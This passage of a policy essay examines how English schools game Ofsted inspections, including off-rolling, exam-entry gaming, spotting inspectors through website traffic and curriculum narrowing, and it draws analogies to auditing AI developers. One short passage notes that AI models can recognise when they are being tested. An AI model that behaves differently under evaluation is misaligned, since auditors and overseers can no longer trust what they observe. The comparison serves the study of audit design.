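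The most harmful tactic is off-rolling. Owen (2019), in *What is off-rolling, and how does Ofsted look at it on inspection?*, defines it as removing a pupil from the school's register without a permanent exclusion, mainly in the school's interest rather than the pupil's. It includes pressing parents to withdraw a child, but not a family's free choice of home education. Ofsted now also counts it as off-rolling when a school, in its own interest, keeps pupils at home or on part-time timetables without formally suspending them.

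YouGov's *Exploring the issue of off-rolling* (2019), a survey and set of interviews for Ofsted, describes how off-rolling happens. In one department head's account, managers ask staff to record every incident involving a particular pupil. The managers then meet the parents, tell them it will be difficult for the child to stay, and offer to arrange a move. Another teacher suspected that some schools threatened a permanent exclusion followed by a place in a pupil referral unit, which teaches children outside mainstream schools. Interviewees thought that parents who didn't know their rights were the easiest to pressure. One interviewee said the school got "very scared" when parents brought in lawyers.

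If a pupil who would have scored below average leaves before the GCSE exams, the school's average rises. An inspector may mistake the rise for better teaching, while the pupil may end up with no school. Ofsted's *Off-rolling* (2019) reports that more than 20,000 pupils left their state secondary school between January 2017, when they were in Year 10, and January 2018, when they should have been in Year 11, the GCSE year. About half did not reappear at another state school. Some of them may have moved to private schools or home education, but Ofsted did not have the data to check.

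Ofsted used a statistical model to find about 340 schools that, two years running, had lost an exceptional number of pupils compared with schools with similar intakes. Between September 2018 and June 2019 it inspected around 100 schools with high pupil movement, but only five of the published reports mentioned off-rolling. Many schools had innocent explanations, such as families moving away or a specialist school nearby. Off-rolling may have been uncommon even in these schools, or inspectors may have struggled to prove why a pupil left when the school had written the records.

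One of the clearer cases of off-rolling was at Ormiston Denes Academy in Suffolk. The school kept some pupils who attended a referral unit on its register until the end of Year 10, then removed them at the start of Year 11. Inspectors called the practice "well-established" and found that the school was following local custom instead of national guidance, according to Schools Week's *Ormiston school rapped for off-rolling pupils to PRU*. Ofsted graded the school inadequate.

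Off-rolling seems to be aimed more at league tables than at inspectors. About half of the 1,018 teachers in YouGov's survey thought league-table position was the main reason for it, while about 15% named the Ofsted grade. Some schools had both in mind, because Ofsted looks at exclusions as well as results, and off-rolling leaves no exclusion on the record. A few interviewees also described a practice aimed only at inspectors, in which schools briefly took pupils off the register during an inspection to improve their absence figures, then put them back.

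Schools can also improve their scores by changing which exams pupils take. In 2016 the government was introducing Progress 8, which compares pupils' results across eight subjects with those of pupils who had similar results at the end of primary school. Tes' *Ofsted to penalise schools for 'gaming' league tables* (2016) reports that the PiXL Club, a partnership of more than 1,500 schools, had advised heads to enter whole year groups for qualifications such as the European Computer Driving Licence. One of its organisers replied that pupils gained recognised qualifications and heads kept their jobs, so it was hard to see who lost. Sean Harford, Ofsted's national education director, said that depended on whether the qualification was right for the pupil. He said inspectors would mark down schools that chose courses only for the points, and would give less weight to a Progress 8 score that a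 school had distorted.

Inspectors later found that Ormiston Bolingbroke Academy in Cheshire had done this by entering all its 14- to 16-year-olds for two vocational courses. The inspectors thought this inflated the school's progress score and partly hid how badly pupils had done in English, mathematics and science, according to Tes' *Ofsted downgrades Ormiston academy for 'gaming'*. Ofsted put the school in special measures. The school had stopped the practice by then, but pupils in Years 10 and 11 were still taking the courses. The case fits Hussain's suggestion that inspectors discourage gaming by looking at how a school gets its results, though it doesn't show how many other schools escaped notice.

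### Predicting the visit

A school that knows when inspectors are coming has more time for all of this. Ofsted gives short notice to limit this, but its staff used to look at key documents on a school's website between two and 14 days before the visit. These included policies that hardly anyone else reads, so a school could easily spot a sudden rise in views.

Some school IT staff check their website traffic for visits from Ofsted, which may signal an upcoming inspection. Whittaker's *Ofsted was aware of 'gaming' school inspection alerts* describes 2015 discussions of an "Ofsted early warning" system on Edugeek, a forum for school IT workers. In 2016 a user shared a guide to listing a website's visitors by internet provider in Google Analytics, which records site visits, and searching the list for "Ofsted". Google later removed that feature, so schools started looking for visitors who downloaded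 several documents at once. One senior leader said IT teams did this at every school the leader had worked with, whenever an inspection was due.

A company then automated the method. Whittaker reported in *Revealed* (2023) that Greenhouse School Websites had built an algorithm to recognise inspectors and had automatically signed up its more than 2,000 client schools. The system sent schools an alert about a "possible Ofsted visitor" and, the next day, a list of the documents the visitor had viewed. Schools paid nothing extra and could opt out, which several did, including some large academy trusts. One interim head said she hadn't realised her school was part of it.

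Greenhouse School Websites' *Ofsted inspection framework* says that an inspector typically looks at a handful of pages and about 30 documents, while an automated search program visits every page. The company says 51 schools have confirmed since November 2025 that they benefited from the system. These schools received their first alert 7 to 110 days before the inspection, with a median of 40 days.

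These figures don't show that the alerts work, because they leave out every school that received an alert but no inspection. Edugeek users reported false alarms. The company accepts that Ofsted reads school websites for other research and that a school's own staff can trigger an alert. If false alarms are common, most schools due an inspection will get at least one in the months beforehand, whether or not the system can recognise an inspector.

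Ofsted was slow to respond in public. It first said it was not aware of this particular system, then admitted that it knew of such systems but would not say for how long, or whether it had acted. In *Schools*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Gibb (2023) says that Ofsted had known about the problem "without firm evidence". Hinds (2024), in *Schools*, says that by January 2024 Ofsted had changed how and when inspectors look at websites, and was considering ways to disguise their online visits. Ofsted refused to give details, but Whittaker, in *Ofsted tightens inspection early warning alert loophole*, understood this to mean that inspectors would download documents much closer to the phone call, and perhaps use virtual private networks to hide where they were connecting from.

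Greenhouse and Ofsted still disagree about whether website traffic can predict an inspection. Chantler-Hicks, in *Ofsted 'confident' schools can't predict inspections using website downloads*, reports that in 2026 Greenhouse posted figures on LinkedIn for 11 schools that were notified of an inspection on 5 May. Their first alerts had come between 13 and 77 days earlier. An Ofsted spokesperson told Schools Week that Ofsted was "confident" nobody could predict an inspection from website traffic. The company's claims surprised two former inspectors.

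It is also unclear how much a warning helps. Greenhouse School Websites' *Early Notification of Ofsted Website Activity* tells schools that the alerts won't change Ofsted's assessment, and quotes staff at inspected schools who were glad of the time to prepare, including a head who said it had saved a lot of stress. One infant school whose federation praised the alerts still dropped from outstanding to good. Murphy's *Heads' sharp practices to game Ofsted only raise the stakes* argues that a week is too short for real improvement, so a warning mainly benefits schools that want to send difficult pupils away or bring in extra leaders. Murphy, who runs a group of academies, also thinks it unfair that only some schools have the technology. The date windows the government announced in December 2026 should reduce this unfairness, but they will also give every school more time to stage-manage a visit.

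AI auditors could similarly reveal what they plan to examine. If they read documents on a developer's own computers, the developer could see which files they opened and guess what they would ask about next. A separate problem is that some AI models can recognise when they are being tested.

### Teaching to the inspection framework

Narrowing is harder to spot than a hidden exercise book, because everything the inspector sees may be real. The loss is in whatever the school has neglected to achieve it. Ehren and colleagues list five forms from De Wolf and Janssens:

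| Form | What the school does | What it neglects |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel vision | Schedules more lesson hours, which are easy to count | The quality of the lessons |
| Suboptimisation | Concentrates on mathematics and literacy because inspectors check them | Other subjects that pupils will need |
| Myopia | Moves pupils to easier subjects to raise scores quickly | Achievement in harder subjects |
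| Ossification | Avoids new methods that the inspection framework doesn't reward | Innovation and adapting to change |
| Measure fixation | Adopts self-evaluation because inspectors look for it | The improvement it should bring |

The scheme classes all five as unintended behaviour, but the boundary is not firm. Ormiston Bolingbroke, for example, chose easier points at the expense of core subjects, and inspectors thought its leaders had done so systematically.

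Under the 2003 inspection framework, each school completed a form about its strengths and weaknesses, which inspectors used to plan their visit. Ofsted's form was supposed to make schools examine themselves honestly, but staff at Northgate tried to work out what inspectors would like to read. A governor with experience of Ofsted told senior staff to mention strengths without overplaying them and to present each weakness with a plan to fix it. The governor expected the inspection to go well if inspectors agreed with the form. Heads of department had to make similar calculations, and one worried that her review listed too many plans and too few things she had already done.

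In 2005 Ofsted introduced a more demanding self-evaluation form. Ofsted no longer expects a written self-evaluation, and schools without one are not at a disadvantage. But the lead inspector still asks leaders about strengths and weaknesses during the planning call, so the governor's advice would be useful even now.

The wording of inspection criteria can also influence what a school teaches. Under the 2019 criteria, inspectors had to consider the "intent" of a school's curriculum. Ofsted said it had no approved curriculum, but the criteria seemed to favour the English Baccalaureate, a set of traditional academic subjects. At a parliamentary hearing, MPs asked Amanda Spielman, then the chief inspector, whether schools that gave more weight to other subjects would do equally well. A head who was unsure might expand the English Baccalaureate subjects to be safe.

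Some habits have no basis in the current rules. Ofsted's guidance on misconceptions says that inspectors don't use pupils' work to judge marking, don't expect any particular amount of it, and don't need written proof that a teacher gave spoken feedback. Ofsted (2015) was already trying to dispel such rumours more than a decade ago. Yet the message at Atam Academy mentioned unmarked books, which suggests that staff still expected inspectors to care about them.

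Many schools also hold practice inspections, known as "mocksteds", in which managers or consultants play the inspectors. These can reveal real problems, but they take up teachers' time and add to the pressure. A parent who commented on Ofsted's 2015 post blamed a head's regular mocksteds for 40 teachers leaving in a year. A single comment can't establish the cause, but it fits the wider research on De Wolf and Janssens's third group, the other side effects, which do harm even when the grade is right. Many English studies report anxiety, heavy paperwork and staff falling ill after an inspection. Some schools put off their own improvement projects while they prepared.

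### Can a school fool every inspector?

Ofsted replies to such stories that it would be "impossible" for a school to game every part of an inspection. Inspectors draw on many sources, including pupils and parents, who can contradict the school. They check whether pupils know what the school says it has taught them, and ask who is absent and why. When Tes published its article in 2012, Ofsted added that attendance and staffing records would reveal any sudden change.

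This works well against crude tricks, because a school that hides exercise books still has to hope that no pupil says anything revealing. But inspectors don't average the standards, so a school that fails only one can gain a whole grade in that area by hiding one problem.

Ofsted also needs people inside the school to speak up, and needs to take them seriously when they do. At Holland Park School in London, whistleblowers prompted an inspection in 2020, but inspectors praised the leaders and graded the school outstanding. The whistleblowers said they told Ofsted straight afterwards that the school had misled it. An investigation commissioned by the school later found that pupils had been off site during the visit, and claimed that leaders had destroyed staff questionnaires. Ofsted remained "confident" in its original inspection, but after the allegations became public it inspected again and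 graded the school inadequate. An AI audit would probably rely at least as much on employees willing to talk, because so much of the evidence is inside the company.

Some preparation improves the school. If an alert prompts a school to correct its safeguarding information, parents benefit whether or not inspectors turn up, although one education consultant asks why the school waited for the alert. Similarly, researchers who study high-stakes tests in the United States expect extra teaching time to help pupils and cheating to harm them, while the effect of coaching depends on how teachers do it. Practice with the format can make a test more accurate, because pupils no longer lose marks by misunderstanding the instructions. In the same way, a head who has rehearsed for an inspection may explain the school's work more clearly.

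Ehren and colleagues point out that inspection improves schools partly by showing staff what good education looks like, and that this can also narrow what schools do. Schools may keep acting out the inspectors' idea of a good school until it becomes their normal practice. This helps pupils if the inspectors are right, but it can spread a bad method just as effectively. The danger is probably greater with AI developers because the science behind any standard is less settled.

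## How common is gaming, and does pressure increase it?

Northgate and the other cases show how schools can influence an inspection, but not how many do. Researchers have mostly tried to find out by asking heads and teachers, and the answers depend heavily on the question. Many say that inspectors saw something unusual, but few admit to misleading the inspectors.

### Older surveys in England

Jones, Tymms and colleagues, in *The unintended consequences of school inspection*, cite two surveys as evidence of window dressing. Brimblecombe and colleagues reported in 1996 that a third of teachers thought the inspector had not seen a typical lesson. Fitz-Gibbon and Stephenson-Forster reported in 1999 that 81% of the heads they surveyed thought inspectors had not seen their school in its normal state.

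But a lesson can be unusual without being staged. Budge's *Inspections can be the last straw for women* reports that Brimblecombe's team also surveyed 821 secondary teachers who had been through a full inspection, and three times as many women as men said they had felt nervous beforehand. Nervous teachers may teach worse than usual and make the school look weaker. Schools in the 1990s also had much longer to prepare, so the figures may be too high for today's visits.

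Ofsted's *School leaders' views on the impact of inspection* also reports a figure of 81%, but for the share of leaders who said inspection had helped them improve by accurately analysing their strengths and weaknesses. Both results can be right, since an inspector may judge a school correctly even when staff behave better than usual during the visit. Heads may also answer more favourably when the inspectorate is asking.

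Newer figures are mostly about pressure. *No improvement* reports on a survey of heads about a then-new inspection framework. Almost 70% were negative about Ofsted's effect on heads' well-being, and eight heads had decided to retire before their next inspection.

A few researchers have looked for gaming directly, mostly in tests. Jacob and Levitt searched for suspicious answer patterns in Chicago schools and concluded that teachers had altered pupils' answers in 4 to 5% of classes. This is probably an underestimate, because careful cheats leave fewer traces. In the Netherlands, Ehren and Swanborn found cheating or other rule-breaking in more than 5% of schools, even though inspectors were watching the teachers. Some teachers only clarified a question, while others prompted pupils with the right answer. About 30% of the schools also excused pupils who were likely to do badly from tests, but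 strong and weak schools did this about equally, so the reasons may have been unrelated to inspection.

### The seven-country survey

The largest survey of gaming in inspections was part of an EU-funded project. Jones and colleagues analysed its first round, from 2011, in which heads in seven countries said how far they agreed with five statements about the side effects of inspection, and 1,122 heads responded to all five. The Austrian heads all came from one region, Styria, and the Swiss heads from five German-speaking cantons.

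To rank the countries by pressure, Altrichter and Kemethofer (2015), in *Does accountability pressure through school inspections promote school improvement?*, counted how many of five features each inspection system had:

- extra inspections for weak schools
- the use of pupils' results as evidence
- a threshold below which a school fails
- sanctions
- published reports on individual schools

England and the Netherlands had all five features, the Czech Republic had three, and Sweden and Ireland had two. Switzerland had one at most and Austria had none. Heads also reported in the survey whether they felt pressure to do well on the inspection standards. Their answers broadly matched this ranking, except that Swedish heads felt almost as much pressure as Dutch ones.

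The table shows the share of heads who agreed or strongly agreed with each statement. The column on pressure comes from Altrichter and Kemethofer, and the others from Jones and colleagues.

| Country | I feel pressure to do well | Inspection narrowed our curriculum and teaching | Inspection refocused our curriculum and teaching | I discourage new methods that don't fit the criteria | Our data made the school look better than it is | Preparation is mainly paperwork |
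|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 96% | 40% | 60% | 9% | 10% | 46% |
| Netherlands | 89% | 51% | 65% | 15% | 15% | 52% |
| Sweden | 78% | 9% | 32% | 12% | 2% | 79% |
| Ireland | 57% | 12% | 34% | 4% | 14% | 37% |
| Czech Republic | 49% | 19% | 7% | 7% | 2% | 84% |
| Switzerland | 44% | 5% | 10% | 34% | 8% | 70% |
| Austria | 31% | 2% | 10% | 4% | 7% | 46% |
| All heads | 65% | 15% | 31% | 10% | 7% | 58% |

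About half of the heads in England and the Netherlands reported narrowing or refocusing, compared with 10% or fewer in Switzerland and Austria. The other effects did not rise with pressure in this way. On average, 7% of heads admitted misrepresentation, with small differences between countries. One in ten heads discouraged teachers from trying methods outside the inspection criteria, but the highest rate, 34%, was in Switzerland, where pressure was low. Paperwork was most prominent in the Czech Republic, where inspectors mainly check whether schools follow regulations.

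The narrowing column is better evidence of harm than the refocusing column, because inspectors are supposed to change what schools concentrate on. For example, a school has refocused if it starts teaching science properly after a critical report, and its pupils benefit.

The averages in the bottom row also depend on who replied. More than half of the complete answers came from Sweden and Austria, where respondents reported little narrowing. If every country counted equally, the average would rise from 15% to 20% for narrowing and from 7% to 8% for misrepresentation.

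### How far can the survey be trusted?

Response rates ranged from 4% for Irish primary schools and Dutch secondary schools to 77% for Austrian secondary schools. In England they were 13% for primaries and 16% for secondaries. The English schools that replied were similar to those that didn't in exam results, inspection grades, poverty and absence, but heads with a grievance against Ofsted may still have been more likely to reply.

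Some of the national figures also come from very few respondents. Only 45 Dutch heads responded to all five statements, so the 15% who admitted misrepresentation were about seven people. The Dutch researchers had chosen many schools that the inspectorate considered at risk, where pressure was probably above average. For this reason, Altrichter and Kemethofer left the Netherlands out of their detailed comparisons between countries.

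Heads may not have answered honestly, particularly about misrepresentation. As a check, the researchers asked teachers in England and the Netherlands whether their head discouraged new methods, and 80% of the teachers' answers were within one point of the head's on the five-point scale. This is a weak test, because random answers would be that close 52% of the time, and most heads answered near the same end of the scale. The check also didn't cover what heads said about misrepresentation. The true rate of misrepresentation could well be higher than 7%, although some of the heads who agreed may have sent accurate figures that happened to be flattering.

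### Is pressure the cause?

With only seven countries, it is hard to separate the effect of pressure from that of their other differences. Sweden in particular counts against the idea that pressure alone leads to narrowing, because 78% of its heads felt pressure but only 9% reported narrowing. England and the Netherlands judged schools partly on pupils' results and set a threshold for failure, while Sweden did neither. Perhaps narrowing depends less on a general feeling of pressure than on whether heads can see which results will decide the grade. Jones and colleagues accept that their results show only an association.

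An older study by Wiggins and Tymms compared more similar schools. It surveyed primary schools in England, where the government published league tables, and in Scotland, where it did not. English schools reported more narrowing. They also reported focusing more on targets at the expense of other aims, and on pupils just below the target level at the expense of other pupils. This supports the idea that published results encourage narrowing, but it is evidence about league tables rather than inspectors.

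Altrichter and Kemethofer also compared individual heads. Those who felt pressure reported much more narrowing than those who didn't, with a gap of 1.07 standard deviations. They also discouraged new methods more, by 0.45 standard deviations, which the comparison of countries had not shown. But almost every English head was in the pressured group, so part of the difference between the two groups is the difference between England and elsewhere.

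The heads under pressure also reported more work on improvement, including self-evaluation and cooperation between teachers, but these gaps were smaller, from 0.24 to 0.44 standard deviations. Altrichter and Kemethofer warn that these heads may feel they ought to report more activity.

Ehren, Gustafsson and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing effects and side effects of different school inspection systems across Europe*, similarly found that, in the systems surveyed, the features that seemed to help schools improve also came with side effects. They used answers from 2,239 heads in the same project. The most effective systems added targeted inspections to regular ones, looked at both teaching and results, and published a report on each school. Heads under targeted inspection also reported narrowing teaching and discouraging new methods.

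### What a bad grade costs a head

Head teachers in England have good reason to feel pressure. *The impact of subjective school ratings on principal compensation and turnover* (Hussain, Scrutinio and Telhaj, 2026) followed the careers of heads at 1,712 secondary schools inspected between 2006 and 2008, from three years before inspection to three years after. It compared heads whose school's grade changed with those whose school kept its grade.

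A downgrade cut a head's pay by about 2.7% compared with heads whose school's grade had not changed. An upgrade raised pay by about 1.2%, but this could be due to chance. The effect of a downgrade was similar when Hussain and colleagues counted only grades that were worse than the school's and head's records would have predicted. School governors, who set heads' pay, therefore seem to have treated the grade as new information.

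Larger falls in grade did much more harm to heads' careers. When a school dropped from good to satisfactory, its head's pay fell by about 2%, and the head's chance of leaving state schools rose by 5 percentage points. When a school dropped from good to a fail, pay fell by about 8% and the chance of leaving rose by 23 percentage points. The pay figures cover only heads who stayed in state schools, so they exclude those who lost their careers there. Heads who took a school from satisfactory to good earned about 6% more, but moving from good to outstanding made no difference to pay.

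Telhaj (2026), in *When Ofsted downgrades schools, headteachers pay the price*, calls this "a high-risk, low-reward system". The research charity NFER also found that fewer heads stayed in post at schools rated inadequate, particularly in the first year after the downgrade.

The pattern also appears in Texas. *Performance Information and Personnel Decisions in the Public Sector* compares elementary schools there that were just above and just below the boundaries between official ratings. Heads whose schools narrowly reached "acceptable" were more likely to keep their jobs and earned more than equally effective heads whose schools narrowly missed it. The higher boundaries had no such effect, so a very small difference in pupils' results could alter a head's career only at the bottom of the scale.

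In England, a downgrade also reduced a deputy or assistant head's chance of becoming a head by about 30%, but did not noticeably affect classroom teachers' pay. Senior staff therefore had the most to lose, and they also supply much of the inspectors' evidence. This gives heads near the failing line a strong motive to game inspections, but these studies did not measure whether they did. The same motive could push them to improve the school, which would fit the gains Allen and Burgess found among schools that narrowly failed. If a poor audit could end the career of an AI developer's head of safety, that person might also respond in either way.

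### Why honest schools narrow

Social scientists often explain gaming with two general rules. Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell set out in 1976, holds that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it is meant to monitor. Goodhart's law, which comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 work on monetary policy, holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials try to use it for control. Both laws predict that higher stakes will cause trouble, but not how much or what kind. The seven-country survey's findings on narrowing fit these laws, but its findings on misrepresentation do not clearly fit them.

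The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom offered a more precise explanation in 1991. In their multitask model, an employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. If the employer rewards the measured work more strongly, the worker does more of it and less of the rest, even if nobody lies. Hussain similarly writes in Education Next that gaming may arise when the available measures cover only one part of a many-sided outcome.

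In an example with invented numbers, a school has 10 units of effort to divide between work that inspectors check, *a*, and work that they don't, *b*. Its true quality is √*a* + √*b*, so each extra unit of effort on the same work adds less than the one before, much as a tenth hour of reading practice in a week helps a pupil less than the first. Quality is therefore highest, at 4.47, when the school puts 5 units into each.

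Now suppose the grade makes inspected work count double for the head, who therefore tries to maximise 2√*a* + √*b*. The head moves effort towards inspected work until one more unit would add the same value in either place. An extra unit is worth about 1/√*a* on inspected work and 1/(2√*b*) on other work. These are equal when *a* is four times *b*, so the head puts 8 units into inspected work and 2 into other work.

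| Situation | Total effort | Inspected work (*a*) | Other work (*b*) | √*a* | √*b* | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 10 | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| Inspected work counts double | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| Counts double, and effort rises | 12 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 3.10 | 1.55 | 4.65 |
| Counts triple, and effort rises | 12 | 10.8 | 1.2 | 3.29 | 1.10 | 4.38 |

In the second row, the inspected part of the school's quality has risen by 26%, but the school's overall quality has fallen by 5%. An inspector who looked only at *a* would report a large improvement.

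Inspection may also make people work harder. If total effort rises to 12 units and the head divides it in the same proportions, quality reaches 4.65, which is higher than before inspection, although the uninspected part is still 31% worse. Effort has to rise by about 11% to make up for the uneven split. If inspected work counts triple, effort has to rise by 25%, so the same 12 units would leave quality lower than before inspection. More pressure is therefore worthwhile only if it produces enough extra effort to offset the more uneven split.

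### Narrowing and real gains

The example shows how inspection can improve failing schools while also causing widespread narrowing. *Receiving a negative Ofsted grade* (Munoz Chereau, 2023) cites some studies that found faster recovery after a poor grade and another that found a narrower curriculum. Hussain suggested that a failing school may have a lot of unused effort to draw on, in which case it may resemble the third row of the table. A school whose staff already work as hard as they can is closer to the second row, because they can only shift effort from one task to another. This might help explain why Rosenthal found a small drop in results across ordinary inspected schools.

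Hussain found no sign that failed schools had inflated their test scores, but those scores covered only mathematics and English, which inspectors looked at closely. The scores don't show what happened to music, history or any other subject the tests left out. If those subjects suffered, the overall gain was smaller than the gain in scores, and could even have been a loss.

An AI developer with a small safety team could face the same choice. If auditors closely examined its tests for help with biological weapons but barely looked at its protection against theft of its AI model, managers might move staff from security to testing. The theoretical model predicts this, but no one has measured it in AI companies. The audit would show better testing, but someone would also have to check the security work that had lost staff to learn whether the company had become safer.

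## Why did England drop the single-word grade, and what happened next?

In January 2023 Ruth Perry, the head of a primary school in Reading, took her own life. Inspectors had visited two months earlier, and Ofsted was about to lower the school's grade from the highest to the lowest. In September 2024 the government ended the single overall grade for state schools in England.

### The inspection at Caversham

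Perry's school, Caversham Primary, had gone 13 years without an inspection, because until 2021 Ofsted did not routinely revisit schools it had graded outstanding. Ofsted phoned at 1pm on 14 November 2022, and the inspectors arrived the next day. They judged the school inadequate because of weaknesses in safeguarding. Yet the lead inspector told the chair of governors that the school had a robust safeguarding culture and that all the children felt safe. The inspection team's longest estimate for fixing the problems was 30 working days.

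These details come from *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Deaths* (Connor, 2023), which the senior coroner for Berkshire sent to Ofsted, the government and the local council after the inquest. Perry had no relevant history of mental illness. Her health deteriorated during and after the inspection. She sought help, but Ofsted's confidentiality rules left her feeling unable to discuss the likely result in any detail. She died on 8 January 2023, before Ofsted had published its report.

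The coroner's conclusion was "Suicide, contributed to by an Ofsted inspection carried out in November 2022". The legal test was whether the inspection had contributed more than minimally to the death. Connor found that parts of the inspection had lacked fairness, respect and sensitivity, but asked people to focus on the system rather than on individual inspectors. Ofsted gave inspectors very little training in dealing with a distressed head teacher, and it had no policy on pausing an inspection for that reason.

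Connor illustrated her objection to the overall grade with two imaginary schools. School A is good apart from safeguarding problems it can fix quickly, while school B is dreadful in every respect. Both would be labelled "inadequate", and if a local authority ran them, both could face a change of management and job losses. Connor wrote that nobody weighed the benefit of a simple message to parents against the welfare of school leaders.

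Besides the single grade, she criticised the conduct of the inspection, the secrecy that followed it and the long wait for the report. Dropping the grade alone would not change any of those three things.

### From one grade to a report card

In Ofsted's reply to the coroner, *Prevention of Future Deaths Report (Regulation 28)*, the new chief inspector, Martyn Oliver, apologised for the inspection's part in Perry's death. Schools Week's *Ofsted and DfE given 56 days to say what action they’ll take* reports that Connor, the coroner, had hoped Parliament would use her findings in its own inquiry. In January 2024 the House of Commons Education Committee recommended that ministers and Ofsted develop an alternative to the single-word judgement.

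Ofsted held a public consultation called the Big Listen in 2024, and the overall grade ended that September, according to Education Business' *Ofsted publish annual report for 2024-25*. For the next year, inspectors still graded separate aspects of each school on the old scale.

A second consultation, on report cards, ran from February to April 2025 and drew more than 6,500 responses, three-quarters of them from education professionals. Teachers' and heads' unions opposed any further use of grades. Ofsted kept the grades but changed much of its plan, as Whittaker describes in *Ofsted report cards*. It cut eight proposed areas to six, added a written explanation beside each grade and renamed all five grades, including "causing concern", which had seemed too harsh and became "urgent improvement".

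Ofsted also tightened its definitions of the two middle grades, then called "secure" and "strong". Schools Week had shown readers five pairs of criteria without labels and asked them to tell the two grades apart. More than 3,000 people took part and got two of the five wrong on average, which is only slightly better than guessing. If inspectors had found the wording equally unclear, they could have given similar schools different grades.

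### What one grade does well and badly

The best argument for one grade is that a parent can understand it at once. It is also hard for a school to evade, because the head can't pick the most flattering of six grades to put on a banner by the gate. A single failing grade also gives the government a clear signal to act, and the schools that Allen and Burgess studied did improve after narrowly failing.

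However, a single-word grade hides differences within a school, as Connor's example shows, and can also hide differences between schools when about 90% of them are graded good or outstanding. It also magnifies small differences, because when two almost equal schools fall on either side of a grade boundary, only one may face a change of management. The head bears many of the consequences, even if many people helped cause the problems.

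Parents seem to want grades, but not necessarily a single one. Research for the Big Listen, which Ofsted cites in its 2025 consultation report, found that 38% of parents and 29% of professionals supported single-word judgements of overall effectiveness. YouGov then polled 1,090 parents for Ofsted:

- 66% wanted Ofsted to keep grading schools on a scale, and 10% were opposed.
- 67% preferred the proposed report card to the existing reports, and 15% preferred the existing ones.

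These polls measure what parents like, not how they use grades. Munoz-Chereau and colleagues found that families with a choice avoid schools with poor grades, which suggests that some parents act on them. Those parents may have gained little, because the old grades predicted exam results poorly.

The government can also intervene without an overall grade. Under the new system, "urgent improvement" in any one area puts a school in a category of concern, which leads to a change of management. This addresses the worry that several grades would let a failing school escape intervention. It also means report cards have kept most of the old system's penalties.

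Connor's two schools would now receive very different report cards, but both could still be placed in a category of concern. School A's best protection is that inspectors can suspend a visit while an otherwise sound school fixes its safeguarding. Even the longest estimate for fixes at Caversham, 30 working days, would have been well within the three-month limit on suspensions.

### The first report cards

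Ofsted's *State-funded schools inspections and outcomes as at 31 March 2026* (2026) gives the results of the first 921 full inspections under the new system. The table shows the percentage of schools that received each grade. Rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Area | Urgent improvement | Needs attention | Expected standard | Strong standard | Exceptional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
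| Inclusion | 1 | 9 | 52 | 36 | 1 |
| Curriculum and teaching | 2 | 20 | 60 | 16 | 1 |
| Achievement | 3 | 27 | 53 | 16 | 1 |
| Attendance and behaviour | 2 | 14 | 52 | 32 | 1 |
| Personal development and wellbeing | 1 | 5 | 53 | 40 | 2 |
| Leadership and governance | 2 | 12 | 61 | 23 | 1 |

The grades are more spread out than the old ones. Three in ten schools fell short of the expected standard in achievement, compared with one in 20 in personal development and wellbeing. The 921 schools make up only 4% of state schools and are not a representative sample. The first 125 volunteered, so they were probably better prepared than most. But Ofsted visits weaker schools more often, and 18% of the 921 had been below "good" at their last full inspection, compared with about 8% to 10% of all schools.

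Eight schools failed the safeguarding judgement. All eight also received "urgent improvement" for leadership, and six received it in at least one other area, so at most two resembled Connor's school A.

Ofsted had promised a more detailed picture of each school, and whether it has delivered one depends on how you count mixed grades. Official figures show that 73% of schools received a mix of grades across the six core areas, but an October 2026 investigation by Tes found that Ofsted had judged only 5% of schools to have both strengths and weaknesses. Both figures can be right if Tes counted only schools with grades both above and below the expected standard. A school with three "expected" and three "strong" grades, for example, has a mix but no weakness.

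The new grades seem to overlap a good deal, as von Stumm and colleagues found with the old ones. By a rough calculation from the table, if a school's grade in one area were unrelated to its grades in the others, about 3% of schools would be at the expected standard in all six areas, and more than half would have grades on both sides of that standard. The actual figures are 16% and roughly 5%. The achievement grade matched the curriculum and teaching grade in 80% of schools, which makes sense because good teaching should help pupils achieve more.

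Chantler-Hicks reports that schools with more disadvantaged pupils were more likely to get low grades for achievement, and for attendance and behaviour, in the first academic year. Grades also varied widely by region. Greensheets' *‘Enough is enough’ says Oliver, as Ofsted annual report published* (2026) cites the December 2026 annual report, in which 51% of London schools were strong or exceptional for leadership and governance, compared with 20% in the rest of England. In the North West, 41% of secondary schools fell below the expected standard for achievement, more than three times the London rate. London's schools may be better, but inspectors in different regions may also apply the standard differently, and these figures can't separate the two explanations.

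### What heads think of the new system

Education Business' *Ofsted releases first annual report since new framework* reports 220 complaints about 4,640 inspection activities at schools in 2025-26, or about 5%. The year before, according to Schools Week, there were 310 complaints about 8,030 activities, or about 4%. The higher rate is weak evidence of discontent with report cards, because most of the 4,640 activities took place under the old rules. The reporting year runs from April to March, and the new inspections began only in November.

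A survey in June 2026 asked more directly. Christine Gilbert, a former chief inspector who reviewed Ofsted's response to Perry's death, had recommended that an independent body survey schools after inspection. Ofsted had still not arranged this, although Gilbert had since become its chair, so five academics and former senior inspectors ran their own survey. They received 100 replies from schools inspected under the new system. Education Uncovered's *Headteacher survey raises yet more questions for Ofsted* gives the main results:

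- 15% of the heads thought the new system was an improvement on the old one, while 49% disagreed.
- 53% disagreed that they had spent "just a little time" preparing.
- Nearly a quarter disagreed that the inspection process was supportive.
- Eight heads said they would leave the profession because of the inspection.

Replies came from about one in 15 of the schools with a published report by then. The team checked whether the schools that replied were typical of the whole group in grades, disadvantage, age group and type of school. The only clear difference was that heads of local-authority schools replied more often than heads of academies. Heads with poor grades were therefore not over-represented, but heads who had found the inspection upsetting may still have been more likely to reply than others with the same grade.

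Twenty-four of the heads also said that inspectors had not taken enough account of their school's circumstances, and one of them wouldn't recommend that anyone take over a school in a deprived area under these rules. If other heads agree, harsh grades could make it harder to recruit good leaders where pupils need them most.

Ofsted's *Annual report and accounts 2025–26* (2026) is more positive. Oliver writes in it that much of the feedback describes the new process as fairer and "more human". Some heads in the survey did say that inspectors kept checking whether they were all right. Considerate inspectors may make the two days easier, but they don't change what happens to a head after a bad grade.

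### A second round of changes

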